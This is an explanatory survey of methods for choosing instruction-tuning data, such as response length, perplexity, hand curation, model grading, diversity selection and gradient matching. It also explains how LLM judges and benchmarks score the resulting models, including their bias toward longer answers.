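# Simple rules for choosing instruction-tuning data: length, perplexity, model rewrites and the judges that score them

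## Instruction tuning, data selection and how the results are scored

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains a language model to answer requests rather than just continue text. Developers take a model that has already learned from a very large body of text and train it on thousands of example requests with answers, so that it learns to produce similar answers. Since 2023, many researchers have studied which examples work best.

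Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, selected the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from Alpaca, a public dataset of 52,000, without checking whether the answers were right. Two language models, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, judged a model trained on these examples to be better than one trained on LIMA, a set of the same size that researchers had curated by hand, and one trained on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo had scored highest. Measuring length costs almost nothing, while hand curation and model scoring cost a good deal, so the result casts doubt on both the expensive methods and the judges.

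That comparison used Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023. Most of the founding experiments used it or a model of similar size, and these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

### What the training does

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining it predicts the next token in a huge number of texts, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make the true next token slightly more probable. The model then writes fluently, but it may well continue a question with more questions, as a web page might. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, describe the usual order as pretraining, then instruction tuning, then optionally reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is further training guided by people's preferences between answers. Experiments on data selection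 mostly stop after instruction tuning. That makes it easier to trace a difference between two models to their data, although the number of passes over the data can also differ. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, following the settings of earlier papers, made 3 passes over the full Alpaca set and 15 over each set of 1,000 examples.

Instruction tuning uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining, but it counts only the response. Write $Q$ for the instruction and $x_1, \dots, x_N$ for the tokens of the response. The loss on one example is the average negative log-likelihood of the response tokens:

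$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(x_i \mid Q, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the model gives to the actual next token, given the instruction and the response so far. If the model gave every response token a probability of 1, the loss would be zero. The instruction's own tokens are left out of the sum, so the model learns to write answers rather than requests. The loss does not depend on whether the response is correct, so a wrong answer in the training set changes the model by the same mechanism as a right one.

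Perplexity is the exponential of this average loss, $e^{L}$. Suppose the instruction is "How should I store basil?", the response is "Keep it cool", and each word is one token. If the model gives the three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079. Their mean is 1.386, so the perplexity is $e^{1.386}$, or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens.

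If the last word is replaced with one to which the model gives a probability of 1/1000, the perplexity jumps from 4 to 20. In a thirty-token response whose other tokens together have a perplexity of 4, the same word would raise the figure only to about 4.8. The perplexity of a short answer can therefore depend heavily on one unexpected word, which matters when researchers use perplexity to rank examples. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, give the loss above as one component of such a ranking score.

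Low perplexity also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) report in *Alpaca* that the model they trained on the Alpaca data named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although Dodoma replaced it in 1974. A model that generates such a sentence presumably also assigns it a low perplexity.

### Where the examples come from

Selection starts from a data pool, the full set of available examples. A selection rule scores or samples the pool and keeps part of it. Length and perplexity are surface heuristics, which use an easily computed property and don't assess whether the answer is correct. The natural control for any rule is a random baseline, a subset of the same size drawn at random from the same pool. Without it, researchers can credit the rule for results that come from the quality of the pool.

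One good reason to select data is that pools contain bad examples. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues list several kinds in Alpaca: invented facts, empty outputs, wrong answers and requests for images that a text model cannot draw. Saving money is a weaker reason at the scale of the early experiments, since Taori and colleagues trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples in three hours for less than $100.

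Those faults arose because a language model wrote nearly all of Alpaca-52k. The Stanford team started with 175 instruction-and-answer pairs written by people and prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to write more instructions and answers like them, for under $500. The answers are short. Zhao, Ren and colleagues measured an average of about 65 tokens, and Taori and colleagues noticed that the trained model's answers were also short.

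Evol-Instruct, also known as WizardLM-70k, was built from Alpaca. In *WizardLM* (2023), ChatGPT rewrote Alpaca's instructions over four rounds, either making them harder, for instance by adding a constraint or requiring more reasoning steps, or creating a new instruction in the same domain. ChatGPT then wrote the answers. This produced 250,000 examples, from which the team sampled 70,000 to match the size of a rival dataset. A filter removed failed rewrites, including those whose answers contained "sorry" and had fewer than 80 words, so the data had already been filtered partly by length before anyone ranked it by length.

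Databricks, a data company, created Dolly-15k by having thousands of its employees write more than 15,000 requests and answers, with instructions not to use generative AI. "We're trying to show the model how to behave," its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, said in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023). Although people wrote the data, the team behind the Tülu 2 models dropped Dolly from its training mixture because it had performed poorly in earlier tests.

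Two later pools, OpenHermes 2.5 and WildChat, are far bigger. OpenHermes 2.5 holds about a million entries, which its developer, Teknium, describes as primarily GPT-4 output. Xia and colleagues count 16 sources in it, including MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems. WildChat's requests came from real users. Zhao, Ren and colleagues offered free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to share the transcripts, and collected about a million conversations. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered in roughly three quarters of them and GPT-4 in the rest. The answers average 441 tokens, nearly seven times the length of Alpaca's, so choosing the longest answers selects quite different data from WildChat than from Alpaca. A newer release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, although *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge late spikes in traffic that do not look like ordinary conversation.

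Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and their collaborators tuned the Tülu mixtures by hand. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) describes the Tülu 2 mixture as 326,154 examples from many existing datasets, some with answers by people and some with answers by OpenAI's models. The team shrank the mixture by cutting down the larger datasets, such as FLAN, a collection of academic language tasks recast as instructions. For Tülu 3, according to *Tulu 3* (2024), the team first identified skills on which a model trained with the Tülu 2 data lagged, then built and tested a mixture for each skill, and then combined them. People and chatbots wrote the answers in the public parts, and language models generated the new parts. *Nile-Chat* (2025), which reused the mixtures, lists the new parts as covering mathematics, Python code and instructions with precise constraints.

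In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) restored the examples that had been cut from the datasets behind both mixtures. This gave them pools of up to 5.8 million examples, mostly from FLAN and from Open Orca, a version of FLAN with added explanations. They wanted larger pools because papers on selection typically pick about 10,000 examples from 100,000 to 200,000, whereas developers of deployed models often train on hundreds of thousands or millions. Alpaca is a rather easy test of a selection rule because its examples share one source, one author and one style.

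### Scoring by preference

Some tasks, such as writing a cheerful email to a landlord, have no single correct answer, so the first projects asked people which of two answers was better. Five of Alpaca's developers compared its answers, blind, with those of text-davinci-003, and Alpaca won by 90 comparisons to 89. But they also observed that Alpaca seemed more prone to making up facts, so similar preference scores don't guarantee similar accuracy.

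Human comparison is slow, so researchers soon began using an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score answers or pick the better of two. *Long Is More for Alignment* uses a typical procedure. Two models answer the same instruction, and the judge sees the instruction with both answers and rates each from 1 to 10. The researchers run every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, because judges tend to favor answers in a particular position. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Over 1,030 test instructions, the model trained on the longest answers won 46.3% of its comparisons with the LIMA model, lost 28.3% and tied the remaining quarter or so.

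A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the opponent. In AlpacaEval 2.0, every model answers 805 instructions, and a judge compares each answer with GPT-4-Turbo's. The longest-answers model won 3.16% of these comparisons and the LIMA model won 2.74%, a gap equivalent to three or four instructions. This result favors the same model as the head-to-head comparison, but the gap is much smaller, partly because small models lose to GPT-4-Turbo almost every time, which leaves little room to separate them. Arena-Hard works similarly, with 500 difficult prompts taken from a public site where users compare chatbots.

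In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10 instead of comparing it with another model's. The benchmark has 80 two-turn conversations in eight categories. When Zhao, Ren and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on raw WildChat conversations, the resulting model averaged 6.35, against 6.26 for Meta's own chat version of Llama-2-7B and 8.99 for GPT-4. The 0.09 gap between the two Llama models is weak evidence of a real difference, because the benchmark has only 80 conversations.

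All these scores reflect the judge's biases, especially its tendency to rate longer answers higher, which can inflate the scores of models trained on long answers.

### Scoring against known answers

Ground-truth benchmarks avoid the problem by using questions with checkable answers. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems and is scored only on the final number. BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) contains reasoning tasks on which earlier models did badly. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. It has a strict score and a loose score, which allows minor deviations such as an introductory line before the answer.

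Instruction tuning changes the scores on these tests by very different amounts. Xia and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, on all of OpenHermes 2.5. Its strict IFEval score rose from 19.4 to 46.4, while its MMLU score fell slightly, from 65.3 to 63.9. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that fine-tuning mainly selects a format and style for knowledge the model already gained in pretraining. The GSM8K results complicate that account, because the score rose from 55.1 to 73.2 with OpenHermes but only to 56.9 with WildChat. The most likely explanation is that OpenHermes contains a lot of worked mathematics. A selection rule can therefore raise a benchmark average merely by picking examples that resemble the test.

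Ground-truth scores are also limited, because they barely measure whether a long explanation is clear or an email has the right tone. Judges and benchmarks measure different things, so a rule can do well on one and badly on the other.

### What "alignment" means in this literature

Several of these papers use "alignment" in the title or abstract, mostly to mean that a model follows instructions and answers in a helpful form. This can mislead readers who know the word from AI safety, because the experiments usually don't test whether the model refuses dangerous requests or deceives its users. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues acknowledge that reducing safety risks is a major part of alignment but say they did not explore it. Taori and colleagues warned that Alpaca lacked adequate safety measures and was not ready for general use.

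The omission matters because the choice of data can greatly change a model's safety. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), one of the few studies in this area to measure safety, scored models on toxic statements about 14 groups of people, with lower scores better. The untuned 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 85.7. It scored 34.5 after training on a mixture of human-written datasets and 0.1 after training on ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations with ChatGPT. Pools also differ in what they contain. In WildChat, automatic filters flagged more than 10% of user turns and 6.6% of chatbot turns as toxic, and ranking examples by length or perplexity does not identify those turns.

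## The elaborate selection methods that simple rules are compared with

Researchers usually compare simple rules with four approaches that take more labor or computation. People can choose or write the examples, a strong model can grade them, an algorithm can pick examples that cover different kinds of request, or a program can look for examples that would change the model in ways that help with a target task. Each rests on a different assumption about what makes an example good.

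### Curation by hand

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, trained a model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples to test their superficial alignment hypothesis. They took 750 examples from websites and counted the other 250 as written by hand. Both the dataset and the model are called LIMA.

Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 400 of the examples, half on science and technology and half on other topics. The team took the highest-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone, and kept the top answer if its score was at least 10. A program then dropped answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, and those that used the first person or referred to other answers. Another 200 examples were wikiHow articles, with the title as the instruction and the article as the response. The team picked the last 150 by hand from a Reddit forum for creative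 writing, because the most popular comments on Reddit tend to be jokes.

The authors wrote 200 instructions and their answers in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. Thirteen of the instructions were toxic or malicious, and the answers to these are at least partial refusals. The other 50 "manual" examples came from an existing collection of language tasks, and the authors edited some of them to match the style of their own.

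LIMA was curated by hand on the assumption that good training data combines varied requests with helpful answers in a consistent style, but the procedure also favored long answers. Based on the averages for each source, a LIMA response has about 685 tokens, roughly ten times as many as an Alpaca response, mostly because the wikiHow articles average 1,811. The procedure also required 400 examples to meet a minimum length, so hand curation already included a good deal of selection by length.

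To evaluate the result, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model and collected 300 test requests. For each request, crowd workers compared two models' answers and chose the better one or called a tie. LIMA won or tied 43% of its comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003, as those systems stood in April 2023. The workers also tended to prefer LIMA to a model of the same size trained on all 52,000 Alpaca examples. Zhou and colleagues graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and rated 25 as excellent and 6 as failures.

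One weakness is that the authors also wrote 230 of the 300 test requests. They split into separate groups for training and testing, but acknowledge that the groups had significant contact beforehand. The human study also has no random baseline, so it doesn't show how much the careful choice of examples mattered. In a smaller experiment that comes closer to showing this, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers scored half a point higher on ChatGPT's six-point helpfulness scale than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers. But the filter removed short answers as well as bad ones, so this experiment can't separate the effect of quality from that of length.

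Zhou and colleagues say the main limitation of their approach is the mental effort of constructing the examples, which is hard to scale up.

They also found that 7-billion-parameter models trained more stably on at least 2,000 examples. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained a model of that size on LIMA's 1,000 examples, so they didn't test the dataset under the best conditions, but the same was true of the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples.

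### Grading by a strong model

In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-Turbo) as the curator. They gave it the instruction and response from each of Alpaca's 52,002 examples and asked it to score accuracy from 0 to 5 and explain the score. They kept the 9,229 examples that scored 4.5 or more. The method assumes that a strong model can recognize an accurate answer, and that inaccurate examples do enough harm to be worth removing.

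GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the filtered data to the full-data Alpaca model on all four test sets, which contained 730 requests in total. It also preferred the filtered model to one trained on about 9,000 random Alpaca examples. Three people compared the larger, 13-billion-parameter versions of the filtered and full-data models on 160 requests. The filtered model won 63, lost 33 and tied 64, so its advantage did not come only from using GPT-4 as the judge.

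The advantage was much smaller on ground-truth benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on the filtered data scored 38.8 on MMLU, compared with 36.9 for the random baseline and 40.9 for the full data. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, it solved one more problem than the random baseline.

Filtering by ChatGPT's scores removed 633 of the 718 coding examples, or 88%, compared with 82% of the whole pool, and the model trained on the remaining data showed no advantage in coding. Chen and colleagues conclude that the data need to stay balanced across categories, which a cutoff on individual scores cannot ensure.

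Filtering cut the smaller model's training time from 80 minutes to 14 and its estimated training cost from $27.31 to $4.78. These figures exclude the ChatGPT call that the method needs for every example in the pool.

The version of AlpaGasus that lost to the longest-answers rule was probably weaker than the original, because it used only the 1,000 top-scoring examples. Chen and colleagues had needed about 6,000 of their filtered examples to match the Alpaca model trained on the full dataset, and using all 9,000 worked even better.

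Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, built a more elaborate grader called DEITA. They noticed that ChatGPT gives most examples similar scores when it grades them one at a time, which makes ranking difficult, so they had it compare versions of the same example. ChatGPT rewrote the instruction in each of 2,000 Alpaca examples five times, making it more complex each time, then ranked and scored the six versions together. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to predict these complexity scores. They trained a second scorer for quality in the same way, except that ChatGPT improved the response instead of complicating the instruction.

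The two scorers then graded a pool of 300,000 examples. DEITA multiplies each example's complexity score $c$ by its quality score $q$, sorts the pool by the product, and works down the list. It skips any example too similar to one already chosen, and stops at a set number, such as 6,000. To measure similarity, it uses a language model to turn each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar content. The paper describes keeping an example if its distance is below 0.9, but that would admit near-copies and reject unusual examples, so the quantity is presumably a similarity.

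DEITA thus assumes that the best examples pair hard requests with rich answers and don't repeat one another. Like LIMA's procedure, it probably favors longer examples. ChatGPT improved the responses partly by adding depth and detail, and a conversation's complexity score is the sum of its turns' scores, so conversations with more turns tend to score higher.

Liu and colleagues compared their learned quality scorer with response length by choosing 6,000 examples with each. On a lower-quality pool of 100,000 examples, the scorer's selection gave an MT-Bench score of 5.67, almost the same as the 5.65 from choosing the longest responses, while random selection gave 4.93. The scorer had a larger advantage over length on a better pool of 300,000, where it reached 6.19, compared with 5.94 for length and 5.84 for random selection.

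The full method did better than either score alone. Mistral-7B scored 7.22 on MT-Bench after training on 6,000 DEITA examples, and 5.89 after training on 10,000 random ones. On the original AlpacaEval, the DEITA-trained model won 80.8% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003, while the model trained on random examples won 56.9%. The MT-Bench gap was smaller for LLaMA-13B, which scored 6.46 with DEITA examples and 5.84 with random ones.

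In that LLaMA experiment, AlpaGasus scored 5.61, below random selection. But Liu and colleagues could not afford to have ChatGPT grade the whole pool, so they applied AlpaGasus to a sample of 50,000. DEITA avoids most of this expense because its two scorers need about 24,000 ChatGPT calls however large the pool is, assuming one call per rewrite and one per ranking. The scorers and the embedding model must still process every example. Xia, Yu and colleagues judged grading by external models too costly for pools of a million examples, and left both methods out of their experiments.

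### Selecting for variety

Diversity methods are based on the assumption that a good training set covers many kinds of request, and that an example adds little if the set already contains a similar one. They usually start by computing an embedding for every example.

One option is k-means clustering, which sorts the pool into $k$ groups. *IterSelectTune* (2024) uses it with the standard objective:

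$$J = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{x \in C_i} \lVert x - \mu_i \rVert^2$$

Here $C_i$ is the $i$-th cluster, $x$ is the embedding of an example in it, and $\mu_i$ is the average of the cluster's embeddings. The algorithm searches for clusters that minimize $J$, the total squared distance from examples to their cluster averages. Drawing examples from many clusters then includes rarer kinds of request that a random sample might miss.

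K-center selection works without clusters. It tries to choose $k$ examples so that no example in the pool is far from its nearest chosen one. *Maybe Only 0.5% Data is Needed* (2023) was an early application to instruction data. Finding the best possible set is hard, so researchers use a greedy version that repeatedly adds the example farthest from everything chosen so far:

$$u = \arg\max_{i \notin s} \; \min_{j \in s} \; \Delta(x_i, x_j)$$

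In this formula, $s$ is the set already chosen, $\Delta$ is the distance between two embeddings, and $u$ is the next example to add. Suppose five examples lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 20, and the algorithm starts with the one at 0. It next takes the one at 20, then the one at 3. The example at 20 might be a rare and valuable request or garbled text, and distance alone can't distinguish the two.

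A quality filter reduces that risk. In *MoDS*, Du, Zong and Zhang (2023) first score every example with a reward model, which is trained on human feedback to predict how good people will find an answer. It scored an Alpaca example that gives 2³ + 3² as 11 instead of 17 at −3.09, and a sound definition of economics at 6.44. After removing low scorers, they use greedy k-center selection on the instructions' embeddings to pick a starting set, and fine-tune Llama-2-7B on it. The fine-tuned model then answers all the instructions that passed the filter, and the reward model scores its answers. A second round of k-center selection picks from the instructions whose answers scored low, and the final training set combines both selections.

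Du and colleagues trained a better model on 4,000 examples chosen this way than on their whole pool of 214,526. Their method combines a quality filter, a variety rule and a search for the model's weaknesses, so we can't tell from this result how much variety contributed.

These methods also depend heavily on the embeddings. *TAGCOS* (2024) compared embeddings from BERT, an older, smaller language model, with embeddings from Llama and with features based on gradients. Llama's embeddings worked best overall. The gradient features did very well on MMLU but only matched random sampling on BBH. Method names can also be misleading. The method that *TAGCOS* calls k-center picks the examples closest to the centers of k-means clusters, which favors typical examples, whereas the greedy algorithm favors unusual ones.

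Embedding methods mostly require computation. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) points out that they need no extra training, because a pretrained model can supply the embeddings. Greedy k-center selection must then measure distances again after each choice, and *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) describes its running time as considerably higher than that of other methods.

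### Matching gradients to a target task

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines a good example as one that reduces the model's loss on a particular task. The method needs a few examples of that task, and it uses gradients. An example's gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, each showing how the loss on that example would change if the parameter increased slightly.

Let $z$ be a candidate from the pool and $z'$ an example of the target task. In the simplest form of training, one step on $z$ changes the loss on $z'$ by approximately

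$$L(z';\theta_{t+1}) - L(z';\theta_t) \approx -\eta \,\langle \nabla L(z';\theta_t), \nabla L(z;\theta_t)\rangle$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters before the step, $\eta$ is the learning rate (the size of the step), and $\nabla L$ is the gradient. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. For a model with two parameters, gradients of (2, −1) and (1, −3) give 2 + 3 = 5, so a step on the candidate with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the target loss by about 0.05. A candidate with gradient (−1, 2) gives −4 and would raise the loss.

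LESS turns this into a practical procedure in four steps:

1. It fine-tunes a model on a random 5% of the pool for four passes, and saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model, after each. It uses LoRA, a cheaper kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters.
2. At each checkpoint, it computes the update that every example in the pool would cause, and compresses it to 8,192 numbers by a random projection. This multiplies the list by a matrix of random 1s and −1s, which roughly preserves how the lists compare with one another.
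3. It computes and compresses the gradients of the target-task examples, and averages them within each subtask, such as one language or one school subject.
4. It scores every candidate by its similarity to these averages, and keeps the top 5%.

In simplified form, the score of candidate $z$ is

$$\text{score}(z) = \max_j \sum_{i=1}^{N} \eta_i \cos\big(g_{ij},\, u_i(z)\big)$$

$N$ is the number of checkpoints, here four, and $\eta_i$ is the average learning rate during pass $i$. $g_{ij}$ is the compressed average gradient for subtask $j$ at checkpoint $i$, and $u_i(z)$ is the candidate's compressed update, calculated for Adam, the training algorithm that most developers use. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. Taking the maximum over $j$ means a candidate needs to help with only one subtask.

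The cosine corrects for length. Short responses tend to have larger gradients, so selecting by the uncorrected product heavily favored them, and the models trained on that selection were markedly worse.

Xia, Malladi and colleagues applied LESS to a pool of about 270,000 examples. The table gives Llama-2-7B's scores, including those on TyDiQA, a benchmark of questions about passages in nine languages.

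| Training data | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| LESS 5% | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| Full pool | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

LESS beat random selection on all three tests. The paper's better-known finding, that training on 5% of the data often outperforms training on all of it, holds for this model only on TyDiQA. Across the study's three models, it holds in five of nine cases, three of them with Mistral-7B.

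The examples LESS selects suggest that it does more than match topics. For a Bengali question about a passage, a word-matching method chose Bengali examples of unrelated tasks, while LESS chose an English example that also asked for an answer from a passage.

LESS selects data using examples in the format of the target test, which length rules and random sampling do not use. It was given 285 such examples for MMLU, 69 for BBH and 9 for TyDiQA, so part of its gain over the random baseline may come simply from access to these examples. The selection also has to be repeated for each new target, and LESS offers no obvious way to choose data for a general assistant whose future requests are unknown. LIMA, AlpaGasus and DEITA were all attempts to solve that broader problem, so they are closer comparisons for a length rule.

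### When the extra computing pays off

LESS also requires a lot of computing. On a single A100 data-center chip, Xia, Malladi and colleagues spent 6 hours on the initial fine-tuning and 48 on computing the gradients. Selection then took less than a minute, and the stored gradients can be reused for other target tasks. In *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, Yin and Rush (2024) estimate that LESS needs about five times as much computing as selection by perplexity and nearly 200 times as much as selection with a small embedding model.

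They then trained more than 600 models to see whether this was worthwhile. When they counted only the computing used for training, LESS was consistently best. When they also counted selection, methods that match words or embeddings, which need little computing, did better for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. LESS became competitive when a 7-billion-parameter model selected data for a 70-billion-parameter one. They estimate that the model in training must be about ten times as large as the selecting model for LESS to justify its extra computing, or five times for perplexity. Reusing the gradients helps, but with a 7-billion-parameter selecting model, LESS beat the word and embedding methods only when they divided its computing among 20 target tasks.

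*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) questions how much the gradients in LESS add. It compares LESS with a standard text-embedding model and with RDS+, which compares a language model's internal representations of the examples. Similarity to the target examples reliably predicted a lower loss on them only when it was measured with gradients. But a lower loss did not always mean better answers. Llama-2-7B scored higher on four of five tasks when it was trained on 500 of the examples the text-embedding model ranked closest to the target than when it was trained on 500 of those LESS ranked closest. LESS did better with larger selections, but its advantage shrank as the number of examples grew, and it disappeared when the examples came from a different pool.

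*LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computing time by using gradients from only the model's last layer, which can be calculated without working back through the whole network. For a pool of 197,196 examples, the time fell from about 56 hours to 3. The resulting models' scores differed from those of LESS by an average of 1.3 points across four models, five tasks and three selection sizes. Yet with Llama-2-7B and selections of 5,000, the two methods had only about 7% of their examples in common. Zhang and colleagues found that the two selections nevertheless push the model in similar directions early in training, so a method can reproduce most of the benefit of LESS without finding the same examples. The choice of data also had only a modest effect on scores, since random selection differed from the new method by an average of 2.6 points.

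## Choosing the examples with the longest responses

The length rule counts the tokens in each response, sorts the pool from longest to shortest and keeps the top $k$ examples, regardless of their content. It needs no scorer, embeddings or gradients. *T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025) reports that selecting from a pool of 52,000 examples took 0.0 hours with the length rule and 1.9 hours with DEITA, not counting the time needed to build DEITA's scorers.

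Two studies proposed this rule in February 2024, for different reasons. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao and colleagues noted that LIMA's responses are much longer than Alpaca's and that training on preferences also tends to lengthen a model's answers. They expected long responses to carry more information and be harder to memorize, so that the model would have to learn a style of answering. In *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Shen (2024) started from the superficial alignment hypothesis. On this view, an example stating that Paris is the capital of France teaches nothing to a model that already knows it from pretraining, and the useful examples show how a helpful person answers. Shen had no direct way to measure this quality and used length as a rough substitute, because people usually find more detailed answers more helpful.

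### The founding results

The Llama-2-7B model that beat LIMA was trained on the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples. The AlpaGasus method would have discarded most of them because GPT-3.5-Turbo had scored them 3.5, well below the method's cutoff. Zhao and colleagues also trained models on the 9,000 longest answers and on the original 9,000 AlpaGasus examples, using identical settings. The model trained on the longest answers won on all five test sets.

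The results are more mixed against random examples from the same pools. With PaLM-2 as the judge, the longest 1,000 Alpaca examples beat a random 1,000 by 72.1% to 9.9%, and the longest 1,000 from OpenHermes 2.5 won by 84.3% to 5.3%. On Evol-Instruct the margin was only 39.7% to 31.2%. The differences in MT-Bench grades were small for all three datasets: 3.96 against 3.74 for Alpaca, 4.27 against 4.03 for Evol-Instruct and 4.18 against 4.06 for OpenHermes. On OpenHermes, the rule won 16 times as often as it lost in direct comparisons but gained only 0.12 on a ten-point scale, so the apparent size of the advantage depends heavily on whether the judge compares responses directly or grades them.

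Shen summarizes comparisons with a winning score. If a model has $W$ wins, $T$ ties and $L$ losses, the score is

$$S = \frac{W - L}{W + T + L} + 1$$

A score of 1 means parity, 2 means the model won every comparison and 0 means it lost every one. On a test set of 252 requests, a Llama-2-7B model trained on the 1,000 longest Alpaca answers had 151 wins, 36 ties and 65 losses against a model trained on all of Alpaca. The difference is 86, and 86/252 is 0.34, so the score is 1.34. Over all five of Shen's test sets, the longest responses had these scores against other choices from the same pool:

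| Pool and number kept | Against full pool | Against random | Against ChatGPT's top scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 1,000 | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| Alpaca, 9,000 | 1.47 | 1.36 | 1.29 |
| WizardLM, 4,200 | 1.19 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| Dolly, 1,000 | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.29 |
| Dolly, 3,000 | 1.15 | 1.25 | 1.14 |

People wrote the Dolly data, so those rows show that the rule doesn't only pick out a habit of OpenAI's models. Shen also trained on the shortest responses, and the scores against the full pools fell to between 0.15 and 0.21. Even at 0.21, the loss rate is 79 percentage points above the win rate. This is weak evidence for long responses, though, because Alpaca's shortest responses include empty ones, and a random sample is harder to beat.

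The two studies disagree about WizardLM, which Zhao and colleagues call Evol-Instruct. Shen got worse results from training on the 1,000 longest examples than on the full 70,000, which is why the table shows 4,200. Zhao and colleagues got clearly better results from the 1,000 longest than from the full set. Differences in training probably explain the disagreement. Shen used the same settings throughout, but Zhao and colleagues made five times as many passes over the small set as over the full one. They also let examples in the small set run to 2,048 tokens but cut off those in the full set at 512. Their comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of choosing the longest examples.

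### Whether the judge simply likes length

A model trained on long answers also writes long answers, which language-model judges tend to favor. Both studies check for this effect, but some of their checks are much stronger than others.

In the crudest check, Zhao and colleagues prevented the Alpaca and AlpaGasus models from ending an answer before the 150th token. This made the two models' answers about as long as those of the longest-answers model, but GPT-4 and PaLM-2 still clearly preferred the longest-answers model. So the judges don't reward just any extra words. But the check puts Alpaca and AlpaGasus at a disadvantage, because a model forced to continue after finishing its answer will probably repeat itself or drift off topic.

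Using prompts to bring the models' answers to similar lengths makes the test fairer. With Mistral-7B as the base model, Zhao and colleagues asked the full-Alpaca model to write a given number of paragraphs, which brought its answers to 197 tokens on average, against 184 for the longest-answers model. For the AlpaGasus comparison, they also asked the longest-answers model to use as few words as possible, and the averages were 143 tokens for AlpaGasus and 158 for the longest-answers model. The longest-answers model won both comparisons under both judges. This is the best evidence in either study that its answers were better at roughly equal length, but it comes from one base model because no prompt the team tried worked on Llama-2-7B.

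Neither experiment included LIMA. For the comparison with LIMA, Zhao and colleagues point out that the two Llama-2-7B models wrote answers of similar length on their five test sets. On AlpacaEval 2.0, however, the model trained on the longest answers wrote a third more than the LIMA model. Zhao and colleagues also raised the cap on answers from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, which made the AlpacaEval answers 27% longer on average and changed the win rate from 3.16% to 3.11%. A higher cap only changes answers that had reached the old one, and much of the added text is probably repetition, so this is weak evidence about the effect of useful-looking detail.

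Using PaLM-2 as a second judge rules out a quirk of GPT-4, but not a preference that both models share. Human readers are a better safeguard. Zhao and colleagues collected 425 human preferences on 100 test instructions and told participants to ignore length. The longest-answers model won 71.0% against the model trained on all of Alpaca, so that advantage isn't an artifact of machine judging. But the full-Alpaca model gave the shortest answers of the main rivals, and people may favor detail even when asked not to. The human study also left out LIMA and AlpaGasus, so only language-model judges support the more surprising claim that selecting by length beats careful curation.

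Shen read 50 pairs of answers, sampled from the 151 wins in the worked example above. In 4 of them, GPT-4 had preferred a worse answer because it was more detailed. At that error rate, 8%, about 12 of the 151 wins would become losses, lowering the winning score only from 1.34 to 1.25. In another 33 pairs, both answers met the request about equally well, GPT-4 chose the more detailed one, and Shen agreed that the detail made it more helpful. If a stricter reader called all such pairs ties, about 51 wins would remain against 65 losses. That calculation is too harsh, since some of the losses might also become ties and Shen didn't sample those. Still, the rule's success on this test depends largely on whether users want the extra detail.

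Shen then removed "level of details" from GPT-4's grading criteria and told it not to let length influence the evaluation. The new verdicts agreed with the old ones 94.17% of the time. So the result doesn't depend on the wording of the prompt, but agreement would also be high if GPT-4 couldn't stop favoring longer responses when told to.

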